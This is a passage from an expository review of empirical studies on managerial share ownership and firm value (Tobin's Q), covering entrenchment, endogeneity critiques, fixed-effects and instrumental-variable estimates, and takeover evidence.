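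The estimate for old firms is 1.91 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. In the 1986 draft, the estimates were −0.125 for old firms and +0.226 for young ones, and neither was significant. The estimates grew in the later version, which used slopes instead of bands and allowed for a general difference between young and old companies. A descendant might also be a worse manager than the founder was, which would lower Q without any entrenchment, although this doesn't explain why the board keeps a worse manager.

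The effects of founding families and large stakes are hard to separate in these data. In the draft, Morck and colleagues counted 43 firms whose two top officers owned more than 20%, and in 38 of them at least one of the two belonged to the founding family. The sample therefore has hardly any evidence about how professional managers with stakes that large would behave. Even so, adding the family variables only changed the middle slope from −1.60 to −1.44, so an average family effect explains little of the fall in firm value.

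### Officers and outside directors

A board's combined stake includes shares held by the people who run the company and by those who are supposed to oversee them. Morck and colleagues therefore separated the holdings of the two top officers, usually the chairman and the president, from those of the rest of the board. The top officers owned 6.3% on average, with a median of about 0.5%, and the other board members owned 4.4% on average, with a median just under 1%.

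Both groups showed much the same zigzag. The slopes were 3.98, −1.56 and 0.78 for the top officers and 4.34, −1.42 and 1.69 for the rest of the board, again with turning points at 5% and 25%. The standard errors are larger because the regression estimates six slopes from the same number of firms, and neither initial rise is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The fall in firm value is surprising for outside directors, who have no executive salary to protect and are less likely to enjoy perks such as the company jet. Morck and colleagues suggested that directors who are safe from challenge may put the company's money into projects that they believe in and the market does not. That is possible, but it stretches the meaning of entrenchment beyond holding on to a job to include persisting in an opinion.

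The draft reported different results for the same people. When holdings were grouped into bands, the top officers' ownership had almost no relation to Q. Firms where they owned 5–20% had a Q only 0.02 higher than firms where they owned almost nothing. The corresponding difference for outside directors was 0.23. Morck and colleagues concluded then that the outside directors accounted for most of the result. If that first conclusion was right, the rise in Q at low ownership could come from directors watching managers more closely, and may have little to do with managers taking better care of money that is partly theirs.

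Demsetz and Villalonga (2001), in *Ownership structure and corporate performance*, also argue that a director may be on the board to represent a family or an investor with a large holding. Such a director's interests are closer to those of outside shareholders than to those of a professional manager, so a high figure for "management ownership" can mean that the owners are keeping the managers in check.

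Even a real entrenchment effect would not prove that anyone had made a mistake. A founder who takes a company public may choose to accept a lower price for the shares in exchange for never facing a takeover. Morck and colleagues thought this could make the arrangement efficient overall, although outside shareholders would still own part of a company whose assets were worth less than they could be.

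### A single hump

Two years later, McConnell and Servaes studied far more firms, 1,173 in 1976 and 1,093 in 1986, all listed on the New York or American stock exchange. Many were much smaller than any Fortune 500 company. The data on shares held by insiders (officers and directors) came from an investors' guide, the *Value Line Investment Survey*. Insiders owned an average of 13.9% of their companies' shares in 1976 (median 6%) and 11.8% in 1986 (median 5%). McConnell and Servaes excluded financial companies. They also excluded the eleven firms with a Q above 6 so that a few extreme values would not distort the curve.

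For 1976 they estimated the quadratic given earlier, which peaks when insiders own 49.4% of the company. For 1986 the coefficients were 3.0644 on ownership and −4.0740 on its square, which puts the peak at 37.6%. At the peak, Q was 0.30 higher than at zero ownership in 1976 and 0.58 higher in 1986. These differences are sizeable, but they occur at much higher levels of insider ownership than the gain of 0.31 that Morck and colleagues had found at 5%. At 5% ownership, the curves give gains of 0.06 for 1976 and 0.14 for 1986.

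After the peak, Q declines slowly. When insiders own 75%, Q is still 0.22 above its value at zero ownership on the 1976 curve and almost equal to that value on the 1986 curve. McConnell and Servaes regarded this rise and fall as broadly consistent with Stulz's takeover model. But in that model firm value is lowest at 50% ownership, where the 1976 curve is almost at its peak. Some of the mismatch may arise because a quadratic is symmetric, so it cannot rise until ownership reaches 40% and then fall sharply by the time it reaches 50%.

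The evidence for the hump is weaker in the 1976 sample. When McConnell and Servaes added controls for debt, research, advertising, size and the holdings of institutional investors, the 1986 peak moved only to 41.8%, but the 1976 peak moved to 69.0%. The squared term for 1976 also lost significance, so they could not distinguish a curve that bends from one that keeps rising. It lost significance again when they measured every variable as a difference from the industry average. The rise held in both years under all these tests.

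Their result is sturdier than the 1988 one in one respect. When they replaced Q with return on assets, which is based on earnings instead of share prices, they found a significant rise and a significant bend in both years, though without the full set of controls. They also found that the size of large shareholders' stakes outside management made no difference to Q. The *Value Line* data did not separate active investors from passive ones, so an average effect of zero could hide a benefit from the active ones.

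### The zigzag fails to reappear

McConnell and Servaes also tried to reproduce the 1988 pattern by fitting the same three-segment line, with turns at 5% and 25%. Below 5%, they found a significant rise in Q in both years, as Morck and colleagues had. Between 5% and 25%, where the 1988 pattern had Q falling, it kept rising. It rose by 0.08 over the whole range in 1976 and by 0.24 in 1986, though only the 1986 rise was significant. Above 25%, the line was flat.

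Firm size was the obvious possible explanation for the difference, so McConnell and Servaes repeated the analysis with only the larger half of each sample, which left somewhat fewer than 600 companies for each year. The slopes were positive up to 5% and from 5% to 25%, and negative above 25%. The last two had the opposite signs to those of 1988. Firm size may still explain the conflict, because the larger half of their sample was a different set of companies from the Fortune 500. A 1995 study by Stacey Kole concluded that differences in firm size could account for the conflicting results, as Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia (1999) report in *Understanding the determinants of managerial ownership*. Basu, Paeglis and Toffanin (2020), in *Insider ownership and firm value*, could not reproduce the 1988 pattern even with Fortune 500 firms from 2003.

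Demsetz and Villalonga thought the zigzag implausible. They accepted that professional managers' interests might change as they acquire more shares, but expected the effect to bend steadily in one direction rather than reverse twice. The earlier example of a manager who first gains the votes to stay and later prefers to leave weakens this objection, because it produced exactly that shape. Their other objection, that the turning points were chosen from the data, is harder to answer. Two larger samples did not show the same turns, as one would expect if the original turning points were partly due to chance.

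### The chief executive's own shares

Hermalin and Weisbach (1991), in *The Effects of Board Composition and Direct Incentives on Firm Performance*, studied a narrower group of owners, the current chief executive and any former chief executives still on the board. They examined 142 companies on the New York Stock Exchange and fitted four segments. Q rose until these executives owned 1%, fell between 1% and 5%, rose between 5% and 20%, and fell above 20%. An earlier draft, which used data on 134 firms from five years between 1971 and 1983, found the same four segments. To try to rule out an effect of value on ownership, Hermalin and Weisbach used earlier holdings to predict current ones.

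These results seem to contradict those of 1988, but the difference may arise partly because a chief executive's personal stake is usually smaller than the whole board's. Q falls between 1% and 5%, where most of the first steep rise had been in 1988, and rises between 5% and 20%, where it had fallen. If a chief executive with 1% typically sat on a board with 5%, and one with 5% on a board with 25%, the first three segments would match those of Morck and colleagues, and only the final fall would differ. Nobody has shown that the stakes correspond in this way. The separate 1988 regression for top officers cannot settle the question, because Morck and colleagues fixed its turning points in advance at the same 5% and 25%.

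A fourth segment also makes the pattern harder to interpret. Two opposing effects can explain one fall in firm value and perhaps a recovery. Explaining why entrenchment is the stronger effect at 3% ownership, the weaker at 10% and the stronger again at 30% requires a reason for it to weaken in the middle, and chance is a simpler explanation.

### 1935 and 1995

All of these samples come from a period of about fifteen years, in which takeovers and share prices changed a great deal. *Were the Good Old Days That Good?* (Holderness, Kroszner and Sheehan, 1999) compared 1995 with 1935, the first year with ownership figures for every company listed on an American exchange. The samples included roughly 1,500 firms for 1935 and 4,200 for 1995, according to *To Have and to Hold*, a summary of the study from Kroszner's business school, Chicago Booth.

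Managers' share ownership rose between 1935 and 1995, although readers of Berle and Means would have expected it to fall. Officers and directors owned 13% of the average firm in 1935 and 21% in 1995, and the median doubled from 7% to 14%. The average value of their holdings quadrupled, from $18 million to $73 million in 1995 dollars. In the very largest firms, the kind that Berle and Means had studied, the percentages were similar in both years. Holderness and colleagues attributed part of the increase at other firms to calmer financial markets and better ways of hedging, which made it less risky for managers to keep so much of their wealth in one company.

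The relation between ownership and performance had not changed significantly. Later authors disagree about what that relation was. Himmelberg and colleagues cite the 1935 data as support for the 1988 pattern. Demsetz and Villalonga describe a narrower result, in which value rose significantly with ownership up to 5% but had no statistically significant relation to it beyond that. On that description, the study supports only the first of the three slopes. The rise appears in 1935, 1976, 1980, 1986 and 1995, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one year's stock market, but it could still come from successful companies giving their managers more shares in each of those years.

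### How far apart the peaks are

| Study | Whose shares | Value rises | Value falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morck and colleagues, 1980 | Board | 0–5%, over 25% | 5–25% |
| McConnell and Servaes, 1976 | Officers and directors | 0–49% | Over 49% |
| McConnell and Servaes, 1986 | Officers and directors | 0–38% | Over 38% |
| Hermalin and Weisbach | Present and former chief executives | 0–1%, 5–20% | 1–5%, over 20% |
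| Holderness and colleagues, 1935 and 1995 | Officers and directors | 0–5% | No significant relation over 5% |

In all of these studies, value is higher when insiders own a little of the company than when they own almost none. All but the last also find that value falls over some range of ownership, but the fall begins at 1%, 5%, 20%, 38% or 49%, depending on the study and on which fall one counts. The different definitions of an insider explain some of this spread, but not the gap between 5% and 38%, because a board and its officers overlap heavily and junior officers generally own very little stock.

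The estimates differ on whether Q would rise or fall if insiders increased their stake in a company from 10% to 20%. The 1988 slopes imply a fall of 0.16, while the 1976 curve implies a rise of 0.08 and the 1986 curve a rise of 0.18. For a company with $1 billion of assets, these estimates range from a $160 million loss of market value to a $180 million gain.

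## The challenge to causation, 1985 to 2001

The 1988 and 1990 estimates compare different companies. They can predict what would happen if a board raised its stake from 10% to 20% only if companies at those two levels are alike in everything that affects Q beyond the few factors the researchers controlled for. When Morck and colleagues published, economists already had a theory of why such companies differ.

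### Each firm at its own best level

In 1983 Demsetz called a firm's ownership structure "an endogenous outcome of a maximizing process". Founders decide how much of a company to sell and investors decide how much to buy, each for their own gain. Founders accept weaker oversight of the managers if the gains from selling are worth more to them.

Suppose a pipeline company is worth most when its managers own 2% of it, because shareholders can check their work by looking at how much gas flows, while a software firm is worth most when its managers own 20%, because their decisions are much harder to check. If both companies are at these levels, raising or lowering managers' ownership would make either one less valuable. But a researcher who compares the two, and adjusts for everything else that makes one worth more than the other, will find no relation between ownership and value. Demsetz's prediction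 of no relation is therefore compatible with ownership having a large effect on value in every firm.

Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, tested this argument on 511 large American companies, including banks and utilities. They measured how much the largest shareholders owned, whether or not those shareholders were managers. The five largest shareholders together held an average of 24.8% of a company, and the figure ranged from 1.3% to 87.1%.

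If owners choose the structure that suits them, ownership concentration should depend on the nature of the business. Demsetz and Lehn expected less concentration in large companies, where a given percentage costs more and ties up more of an investor's wealth. They also expected less in regulated industries, where the regulator limits what owners can do and does some of the monitoring. They expected more concentration in companies with unstable profits, because close monitoring is most useful when conditions change quickly and bad luck is hard to tell from bad management. They also expected more in newspapers and broadcasting, since some people enjoy influencing public opinion enough to give up profit for it.

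The data supported all four predictions. In media companies the five largest shareholders owned 13.3 percentage points more than in otherwise similar firms. Families and individuals accounted for the difference. Institutional investors, who presumably get no personal satisfaction from running a newspaper, held about the same share as in other firms. Ownership of professional sports clubs was also concentrated. The 121 clubs for which Demsetz and Lehn had figures averaged almost two owners with at least 10% each, compared with 0.43 in the main sample, although the clubs were much smaller.

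They then tested whether companies with more concentrated ownership earned higher profits, as Berle and Means's argument implies. To keep profits from influencing the ownership figure, they replaced each company's actual concentration with the level predicted from its size, risk and industry. The estimated relation between predicted concentration and average profit rates for 1976 to 1980 was slightly negative and smaller than its standard error. Using actual concentration led to the same conclusion.

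Morck and colleagues objected that this test fits only a straight line. It also does not show whose interests the chosen structure serves. Demsetz and Lehn mention three companies whose share prices rose shortly after the death of a dominant owner-manager: Disney by 25%, the conglomerate Gulf and Western by 42%, and the coffee company Chock Full O'Nuts by 22%. Investors apparently thought each man's personal preferences had held the price down. Walt Disney, for instance, had kept a large library of old films off television. Demsetz and Lehn see no separation of ownership and control in such cases, since the owner gets what he wants. But the other shareholders do not, and a structure that suits a dominant owner may still lower the firm's market value.

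### Three false correlations

Demsetz's argument predicts no relation between managerial ownership and firm value once researchers have adjusted for everything else, but they can never measure everything else. Himmelberg and colleagues argued that the unmeasured differences between firms could produce the relation that earlier studies had found. They gave three examples, each with two firms that differ only in one thing the researcher cannot see.

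Suppose the owners of one firm can monitor their managers better than the owners of another. They don't need to give their managers as much stock, and their firm is worth more because the managers waste less. A regression of value on managerial ownership across such firms would show the same downward slope that entrenchment would produce.

In another example, one firm has more intangible assets, such as know-how, than another. Owners find it harder to check how managers use these assets than how they use a factory, so they want the managers to hold a larger stake. Intangible assets also raise Q, so high ownership goes with high value, and it looks as if the larger stake raised value by aligning managers' interests with those of shareholders.

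The last pair differs in market power, which raises Q. A firm with weak competitors can also survive a good deal of bad management, so its shareholders want the managers to have a larger stake as a substitute for competition.

| Unmeasured difference | Managers' stake | Q | False correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring | Lower | Higher | Negative |
| More intangible assets | Higher | Higher | Positive |
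| More market power | Higher | Higher | Positive |

Differences between firms could produce a curved relation between insider ownership and Q even if ownership has no effect on Q. If firms with small insider stakes differ mainly in their intangible assets, and firms with large stakes differ mainly in how well the owners monitor, Q will first rise and then fall as ownership increases.

### The bias in equations

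Himmelberg and colleagues put the argument into three equations, in which m is the managers' stake in a given firm and year, and x is the firm's measurable characteristics, such as size and research spending. The unmeasured characteristic, u, differs between firms but stays the same over time. The manager's effort, which includes refraining from waste, is y, and e, v and w are random terms.

Ownership: m = β₁x + γ₁u + e

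Effort: y = θm + β₂x + γ₂u + v

Value: Q = δy + β₃x + γ₃u + w

The owners choose the stake to suit the firm, the manager responds to the stake, and the firm's value depends on that response as well as on the firm itself. Putting the effort equation into the value equation gives:

Q = δθm + (δβ₂ + β₃)x + (δγ₂ + γ₃)u + δv + w

Researchers want to know δθ, which is how much a larger stake raises value by changing what the manager does. Because they cannot measure u, they have to leave it in the error term, along with the chance terms:

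ε = (δγ₂ + γ₃)u + δv + w

An ordinary regression gives the right answer only if m and ε are uncorrelated. But the ownership equation contains u too. If u is unrelated to x and the chance terms are independent of each other and of everything else, then multiplying m by ε and averaging leaves only the part they share:

E(mε) = γ₁(δγ₂ + γ₃)σ²

where σ² is the variance of u across firms. Here γ₁ is the effect of the unmeasured characteristic on the stake, and the bracket is its total effect on value. For better monitoring, γ₁ is negative and the bracket positive, so the bias is negative. For intangible assets and market power both are positive. The bias disappears only if the characteristic has no effect on the stake or no net effect on value.

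In a regression with no other variables, the estimated slope is too high by E(mε) divided by the variance of m. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all firms have many intangible assets, a managers' stake of 15% and a Q of 1.3. The other half have few intangible assets, a stake of 5% and a Q of 1.0. Ownership has no effect on Q. If u is 1 for the firms with many intangible assets and 0 for the rest, γ₁ is 0.10, the bracket is 0.3, σ² is 0.25 and the variance of m is 0.0025. The bias is 0.10 × 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 3. Since the true slope is zero, the estimated slope is also 3, about half of the 6.17 that Morck and colleagues estimated for boards owning up to 5%.

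### Comparing each firm with itself

If u really is constant over time, researchers can remove it without measuring it. They follow each firm for several years and subtract the firm's own average from every figure. Since u is the same every year, it equals its average and drops out:

Q − average Q = δθ(m − average m) + (δβ₂ + β₃)(x − average x) + chance

This is the firm fixed effects method. In the invented example, if the managers of a firm with many intangible assets raise their stake from 15% to 17% and Q stays at 1.3, the estimated slope is zero, which is correct. The method fails if u changes. For example, when a drug company's main patent expires, its Q and the managerial stake that suits it may both fall, which would bring back the false correlation.

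Himmelberg and colleagues drew 600 firms at random from Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts, and followed them from 1982 to 1992. Only 330 remained by the end, mostly because the others had merged or been acquired. The researchers found the combined stake of officers and directors for about 70% of the firms, which gave 2,630 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Many of the firms were small, and insiders owned an average of 32% in roughly the smallest third by sales, compared with 13.4% in the largest third. The sample therefore has many more large insider stakes than the Fortune 500.

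They fitted the same three segments as Morck and colleagues, first treating all observations as if they came from different firms (pooled), then giving each industry its own baseline, and finally giving each firm its own. These are the slopes without other controls, with standard errors in brackets:

| Insider ownership | Pooled | Industry baselines | Firm fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 4.68 (1.13) | 7.38 (1.73) | 0.77 (1.82) |
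| 5–25% | −0.07 (0.31) | 0.43 (0.37) | 0.12 (0.40) |
| Over 25% | −0.57 (0.17) | −0.55 (0.20) | 0.17 (0.26) |

In the pooled data, Q rises steeply until insider ownership reaches 5%, as Morck and colleagues found in 1988. It is then flat until 25% and falls beyond that, where they had found a slight rise. With firm fixed effects, all three slopes are close to zero, and the estimated gain in Q from raising insider ownership from zero to 5% shrinks from 0.23 to 0.04.

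The contrast is weaker when the regression controls for measured characteristics such as size, research spending and risk. The slope below 5% is then 2.88 (standard error 1.34) in the pooled data and 1.62 (1.73) with firm fixed effects. The slope loses significance partly because it is estimated less precisely with fixed effects. Even an estimate of 2.88 would not be significant with a standard error of 1.73.

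McConnell and Servaes's single hump was more fragile. It appeared in the pooled data without controls, but adding controls for the measured characteristics removed it, even without fixed effects. The pooled curve then sloped downwards from the lowest levels of ownership.

Himmelberg and colleagues also tested whether ownership was correlated with unmeasured firm characteristics, as their theory requires. Using the estimates with firm fixed effects, they found a significant correlation for the three-segment line with controls, but not for the quadratic. When they used industry baselines, the correlation was significant for both forms. They concluded that ownership is endogenous, and the evidence tends to support this, though not in every test.

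A separate regression gives stronger support. Measured characteristics explained 41% of the variation in insider ownership, and adding a baseline for each firm raised this to 88%. So lasting characteristics of each firm that researchers had not measured account for much of the variation in insider ownership. This doesn't prove that those characteristics also affect Q, but it makes comparisons between firms hard to trust.

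Fixed effects make errors in the ownership figures more serious. Suppose a company's filings put insider ownership at 10% one year and 11% the next, when it was 10.5% in both. The error hardly matters when firms with 2% are compared with firms with 30%, but it is the entire change when the company is compared with itself. Such errors push the estimated slope towards zero. Himmelberg and colleagues thought this was not a serious problem in their data, because changes in ownership within a firm were related to changes in its size, risk and other characteristics, which one would not expect if they were only errors.

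### Looking for an instrument

Another remedy is to find an instrumental variable, which is something that changes ownership but has no other connection with the firm's Q. The ideal would be a lottery that gave free shares to some managers. If the winners' stakes ended up 10 percentage points higher than the losers' and their firms' Q 0.1 higher, each extra percentage point would have raised Q by 0.01. When the instrument is less simple than a lottery, researchers usually work in two stages. They first use the instrument to predict each firm's ownership, then relate Q to the predicted ownership.

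Managers' shareholdings are not assigned at random, and nearly everything that affects the best level of ownership could also affect Q directly. Hermalin and Weisbach had used ownership figures from earlier years as instruments. Himmelberg and colleagues objected that if a firm's unmeasured characteristics change slowly, last year's ownership reflects them as much as this year's does.

Himmelberg and colleagues used a firm's sales and the volatility of its share price as their own instruments, since both help to predict insider ownership. These might also affect Q directly, because small firms with volatile shares may have better growth prospects, but they argued that controlling for research, advertising and investment should account for this.

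The hump then reappeared in the pooled data, where the coefficient was 6.29 on ownership (standard error 1.27) and −10.8 on its square (2.61), both highly significant. The curve peaks at 29%. The paper puts the peak at 58%, but that is where the curve falls back to its height at zero ownership. With a baseline for each industry, the coefficients were 8.38 (1.78) and −12.3 (3.48), still significant, and the peak was at 34%. With firm fixed effects, they were −10.7 (10.6) and −4.88 (10.8), too imprecise to show whether the curve is a hump or a valley.

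Himmelberg and colleagues called the evidence for a causal effect tentative because the instruments were weak. The size of the estimated effect is another reason for doubt. At its peak, the pooled curve is 0.92 above its level at zero ownership, about three times the gain that Morck and colleagues had considered extremely large. The same quadratic without instruments or controls rises by only 0.06.

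The instruments also appear to affect Q other than through ownership. In the regressions with firm fixed effects, both sales and volatility were strongly related to Q even with ownership held constant. This may be because small or stable firms are worth more for reasons unrelated to their managers' shares. If so, the second stage would attribute part of the effect of size and risk to ownership.

### Does value drive ownership?

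Stacey Kole argued in 1996 that performance affects ownership, rather than a common cause affecting both. Himmelberg and colleagues found the same pattern in their data when they related each year's ownership and value to those of earlier years. They still preferred their own explanation, that the firm's circumstances drive both.

Several researchers tried to separate the two directions of causation by estimating simultaneous equations, one for how ownership affects value and another for how value affects ownership. Each equation needs at least one variable that the other lacks, to serve as an instrument. Demsetz and Villalonga summarise two such studies. Claudio Loderer and Kenneth Martin (1997) studied companies involved in acquisitions and found that insider ownership did not predict Q, but that a higher Q predicted lower insider ownership. Myeong-Hyeon Cho (1998) first reproduced a curve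 like that of Morck and colleagues in a single cross-section of firms. When Cho added equations for ownership and investment, Q affected ownership, but ownership no longer affected Q.

Demsetz and Villalonga ran a similar analysis on 223 of the 511 companies from the 1985 study. They included the stakes of managers and of the five largest shareholders separately, because the two may have different effects. In an ordinary regression, Q was higher where managers owned more and lower where the five largest shareholders owned more. This is the opposite of what one would expect if large shareholders keep managers in check and managers with large stakes are entrenched. Neither relation was significant in the two-equation version.

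However, the estimate for managers hardly changed. On the logarithmic scale that Demsetz and Villalonga used, it was 0.0298 in the ordinary regression and 0.0287 in the two-equation version, but its standard error more than quadrupled. By the second estimate, raising the managers' stake from 1% to 10% would increase Q by 0.07, with a range of two standard errors either way running from −0.22 to +0.36. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as the 1988 estimate. In two smaller samples, one of 186 unregulated firms and one of 135, the estimate did fall to about zero, with similarly wide margins of error.

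The sample also contains little information about entrenchment. Managers owned less than 3% in 138 of the 223 firms and 10% or more in only 28. When Demsetz and Villalonga applied the 1988 turning points to these data, the three slopes had the opposite signs to the original ones, and only the last was close to significant. They took this as a sign that the zigzag had been an accident, though Morck and colleagues had many more firms with large managerial stakes.

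The effect of value on ownership was clearer. As in Loderer and Martin's study, managers owned less where Q was higher, and the estimate was more than three times its standard error. Demsetz and Villalonga suggest that managers sell when their company is doing well because they expect worse to follow. *Why Do Firms Become Widely Held?*, a study of American companies that went public between 1970 and 2001, supports the idea that selling follows good performance. Insider ownership fell most in companies with high valuations, good recent share performance and actively traded shares.

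If insiders sell when the price is high, this could explain the falling part of the curve without entrenchment. Firms whose insiders still own 30% would include many where they never had a good moment to sell, so low value would cause high ownership. Among firms with small insider stakes, such selling would partly hide an alignment effect, because it moves some of the most successful companies towards zero insider ownership. The bonus shares that Morck and colleagues had worried about would have the opposite effect, raising insider ownership at successful firms. Both probably happen, but nobody had measured which effect was larger.

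The study of newly public companies also weakens Demsetz's argument. Variables from agency theory explained only a limited part of how insider ownership evolved, although they should matter most if owners are adjusting the managers' stake to the firm's needs. Insiders' wish to sell at a good price and the ease of finding buyers seem to have mattered at least as much.

### The incentives of chief executives

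Palia's *The Endogeneity of Managerial Compensation in Firm Valuation* (2001) combined firm fixed effects with instruments that were more plausibly independent of firm value. The data were 3,260 observations of 361 firms from 1981 to 1993. Palia counted the chief executive's stock options as well as shares, weighting each option by how much its value changes when the share price rises by a dollar. Options on 1% of the company's shares that each gain 60 cents per dollar therefore count as a 0.6% holding.

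The instruments were share price volatility and the chief executive's age, years in the post and education at a prestigious university. For example, age should matter because younger executives work hard to build a reputation, while those near retirement need a larger financial incentive.

An ordinary regression gave the familiar hump-shaped relation between ownership and firm value, with a peak at 44% ownership, or 47% with industry baselines. But the median chief executive in this sample owned only 0.16% of the firm and the average was 2%, so the estimated peak must rest on very few firms. With instrumental variables and firm fixed effects, neither a linear nor a hump-shaped relation was statistically significant.

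This null result is more informative than Demsetz and Villalonga's. If the relation is logarithmic, as Palia assumed, raising a chief executive's stake from the median to 5% would increase Q by less than 0.1, even at two standard errors above any of the three main estimates. That is well below the 0.31 in the 1988 study, though that figure is for the whole board's stake, not just the chief executive's.

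Palia's result depends on the instruments, however. A chief executive who does well probably stays longer, which would link years in the post to Q independently of share ownership. Palia found no correlation between the instruments and the unexplained part of Q, but this test can miss a flaw that the instruments share.

Much of the variation in the instruments also came from changes of chief executive, and a new executive may affect a company in ways unrelated to incentives. Palia therefore gave each executive a separate baseline and again found no effect. This check is weak because the instruments provide little useful variation for a single executive: age and experience both rise by one each year, and education does not change.

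Palia also added the instruments to an ordinary regression as controls, and the hump disappeared. This could mean that characteristics of the chief executive had caused it. But Morck and colleagues had named long tenure as a source of entrenchment, so holding tenure constant may remove some of the effect the regression is supposed to measure.

### How much a null result shows

Zhou (2001) replied most directly to Himmelberg and colleagues, in a comment on their paper. Insider ownership differs widely between companies but changes slowly within each one, and the fixed effects method uses only the changes within companies. A rise in their stake from 10% to 10.5% gives managers who think about the long term no reason to behave differently that year. Even if the 1988 slope of −1.60 were correct and took effect at once, that rise would lower Q by only 0.008. Zhou concluded that fixed effects might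 fail to detect an effect that exists.

How much ownership changes within firms differs between datasets. In Palia's sample, 36% of the variation in chief executives' incentives occurred within firms. The within-firm share must be smaller in Himmelberg and colleagues' data, where firm baselines and measured characteristics explained 88% of the variation in ownership. The standard errors already reflect this limited movement, and they are not too large for the estimates to be informative, but they don't account for delayed effects. If a manager with a growing stake becomes complacent over ten years, a regression that relates each year's ownership to the same year's Q will miss most of the damage, however precise its estimates.

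Still, the fixed effects estimates count against the original numbers. With full controls, the range within two standard errors of the estimate is −1.8 to 5.1 for the slope below 5%, and −1.0 to 0.6 for the slope between 5% and 25%. Both ranges exclude the 1988 estimates of 6.17 and −1.60, although those estimates were so imprecise that their own ranges overlap with these. Neither range excludes the smaller slopes that Himmelberg and colleagues found with the same controls in the pooled data. The null result is therefore good evidence against very large immediate effects but weak evidence against moderate ones.

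Demsetz's argument also implies that a true zero in the regression could mean either that ownership has no effect on value, or that it has a strong effect and the firm has stayed at its best level. Suppose a firm's Q is 1.2 − 5(m − m*)², where m is the managers' stake and m* is the stake that suits the firm best. Its business changes, m* moves from 10% to 12%, and the managers' stake follows. Q remains at 1.2, so a fixed effects regression shows a change in ownership with no change in value. Yet raising the stake to 30% would lower Q by 0.16, perhaps because the managers would then be hard to remove.

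That second possibility requires someone who can move the stake to its best level. Demsetz and Villalonga doubt that clearly unsuitable ownership structures could last as long as many scattered ones have, since investors would profit from changing them. This is plausible when shareholders are scattered, because anyone with enough money can build up a large stake, but much less plausible when the manager already holds 40% of the votes. The company may be worth more with a smaller insider stake and a new manager, but the current manager has to agree to sell.

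## Direct tests of entrenchment, from 1979

The entrenchment explanation assumes that managers with large stakes are harder to remove, which researchers can check without measuring firm value. Morck and colleagues cited 1979 takeover evidence from the economist Fred Weston, who put the limit for hostile bids at stakes of 20% to 30% and found no successful bids above 30%.

A count of zero means little without knowing how many such firms there were and how often hostile bidders succeeded elsewhere. In the 1988 sample, the boards of 43 firms owned more than 30%. If large stakes gave no protection and hostile bidders acquired 2% of all large firms over some period, the chance that none of the 43 would be acquired is 0.98 to the power of 43, or 42%. If bidders acquired 9%, the chance would be less than 2%. Weston wrote before the takeover wave of the 1980s, so perhaps few bidders had tried.

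### Hostile and friendly bids

The 1980s supplied many more bids. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1987), in *Characteristics of Hostile and Friendly Takeover Targets*, followed 454 of the Fortune 500 firms from 1981 to 1985. In that time 82 of them changed hands, including some that their own managers bought. Morck and colleagues called an acquisition hostile if the target's board had neither negotiated the opening bid nor accepted it as made, even if the firm later escaped to a friendlier buyer. By this definition 40 were hostile and 42 friendly. These are the five-year rates, worked out from their counts:

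| Firms in 1980 | Number | Hostile | Friendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two officers own over 15% | 66 | 4.5% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| Top two officers own 15% or less | 388 | 9.5% | 7.0% | 16.5% |
| Founding family in a top post | 111 | 3.6% | 15.3% | 18.9% |
| No founding family in a top post | 343 | 10.5% | 7.3% | 17.8% |

Hostile acquisitions were about half as common at firms where the top two officers owned more than 15% of the shares, as entrenchment predicts. But only three of these firms were acquired this way, compared with about six if the rate had matched that of other firms, and chance could easily produce such a gap. Friendly acquisitions were more common at firms with large officer stakes, and this difference was much larger and statistically significant. Overall, these firms changed hands more often than the others.

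Morck and colleagues considered whether large owners might have something close to a veto, so that only friendly bids could succeed. A veto could explain why the successful bids were friendly, but not why there were more of them. The individual cases suggest that there were more because many large owners wanted to sell. Outside buyers acquired fourteen founding-family firms in friendly deals, and in eleven of these the founder or the family wanted to get out of the business. The chairmen who sold were 62.6 years old on average, about three years older than the average chairman of a founding-family firm. A large owner who wants to retire and take money out of the company will usually prefer to sell to one buyer at a premium rather than sell millions of shares on the open market.

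This supports the idea that a manager with a big enough stake may leave willingly, but it shows that age and circumstances also matter. For example, a founder who owns 30% of the company may refuse every offer at age 50 but look for a buyer at 63.

Founding families seem to have been better protected than large shareholders in general. The lower rate of hostile acquisitions at their firms is statistically significant and remained after Morck and colleagues controlled for firm size, Q and the officers' stake. Large officer stakes did more to encourage friendly bids than to discourage hostile ones. The targets of hostile bids tended to be old, slow-growing firms in industries that investors valued poorly. These targets had an average Q of 0.52, against 0.85 for the whole sample. Founders more often run younger companies, so hostile bidders may have been less interested in their firms to begin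 with.

### Bids that nobody makes

Smaller firms have larger insider stakes, which makes them better for testing Weston's threshold. Holderness (2003), in *A Survey of Blockholders and Corporate Control*, describes a 1989 study by Wayne Mikkelson and Megan Partch of 240 randomly chosen companies on the New York and American stock exchanges. Officers and directors owned 19.6% on average, and in 27% of the firms they controlled at least 30% of the votes. Between 1973 and 1983, the probability of a change in control was unrelated to how much the managers owned.

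Firms with low managerial ownership received more offers, but their managers were less likely to accept, and the two tendencies apparently offset each other. If, hypothetically, 20 of every 100 low-ownership firms received an offer and 10 accepted, while 12 of every 100 high-ownership firms received one and 10 accepted, 10 firms in each group would change hands. The result is also harder to interpret because Mikkelson and Partch counted bankruptcies and delistings, as well as mergers, as changes in control, and a manager's votes cannot prevent bankruptcy.

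Song and Walkling (1993), in *The Impact of Managerial Ownership on Acquisition Attempts and Target Shareholder Wealth*, found that managers owned less of the target in bids they contested than in bids they did not, and less in bids that failed than in bids that succeeded. This need not contradict the entrenchment explanation, because managers with small stakes have the most to lose from a takeover and bidders choose their targets. A bidder who expects a manager with 35% of the votes to refuse will look elsewhere, so that manager never appears in a sample of bids.

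Comparing targets with firms that received no bid can detect this kind of deterrence. Song and Walkling found that managers owned less of target firms than of other firms in the same industry or firms chosen at random. Anil Shivdasani found the same in 1993 for targets of hostile bids between 1980 and 1988. These results agree with Weston's observation, but they would also appear if managers with large stakes ran their firms well enough to leave bidders nothing to improve.

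Song and Walkling also found that, in contested bids that eventually succeeded, the managers' stake was related to how much the target's share price rose beyond what the market's movement would explain. They concluded that a stake can benefit the other shareholders if managers use it to bargain and do not block the deal. This is the bargaining effect in Stulz's model.

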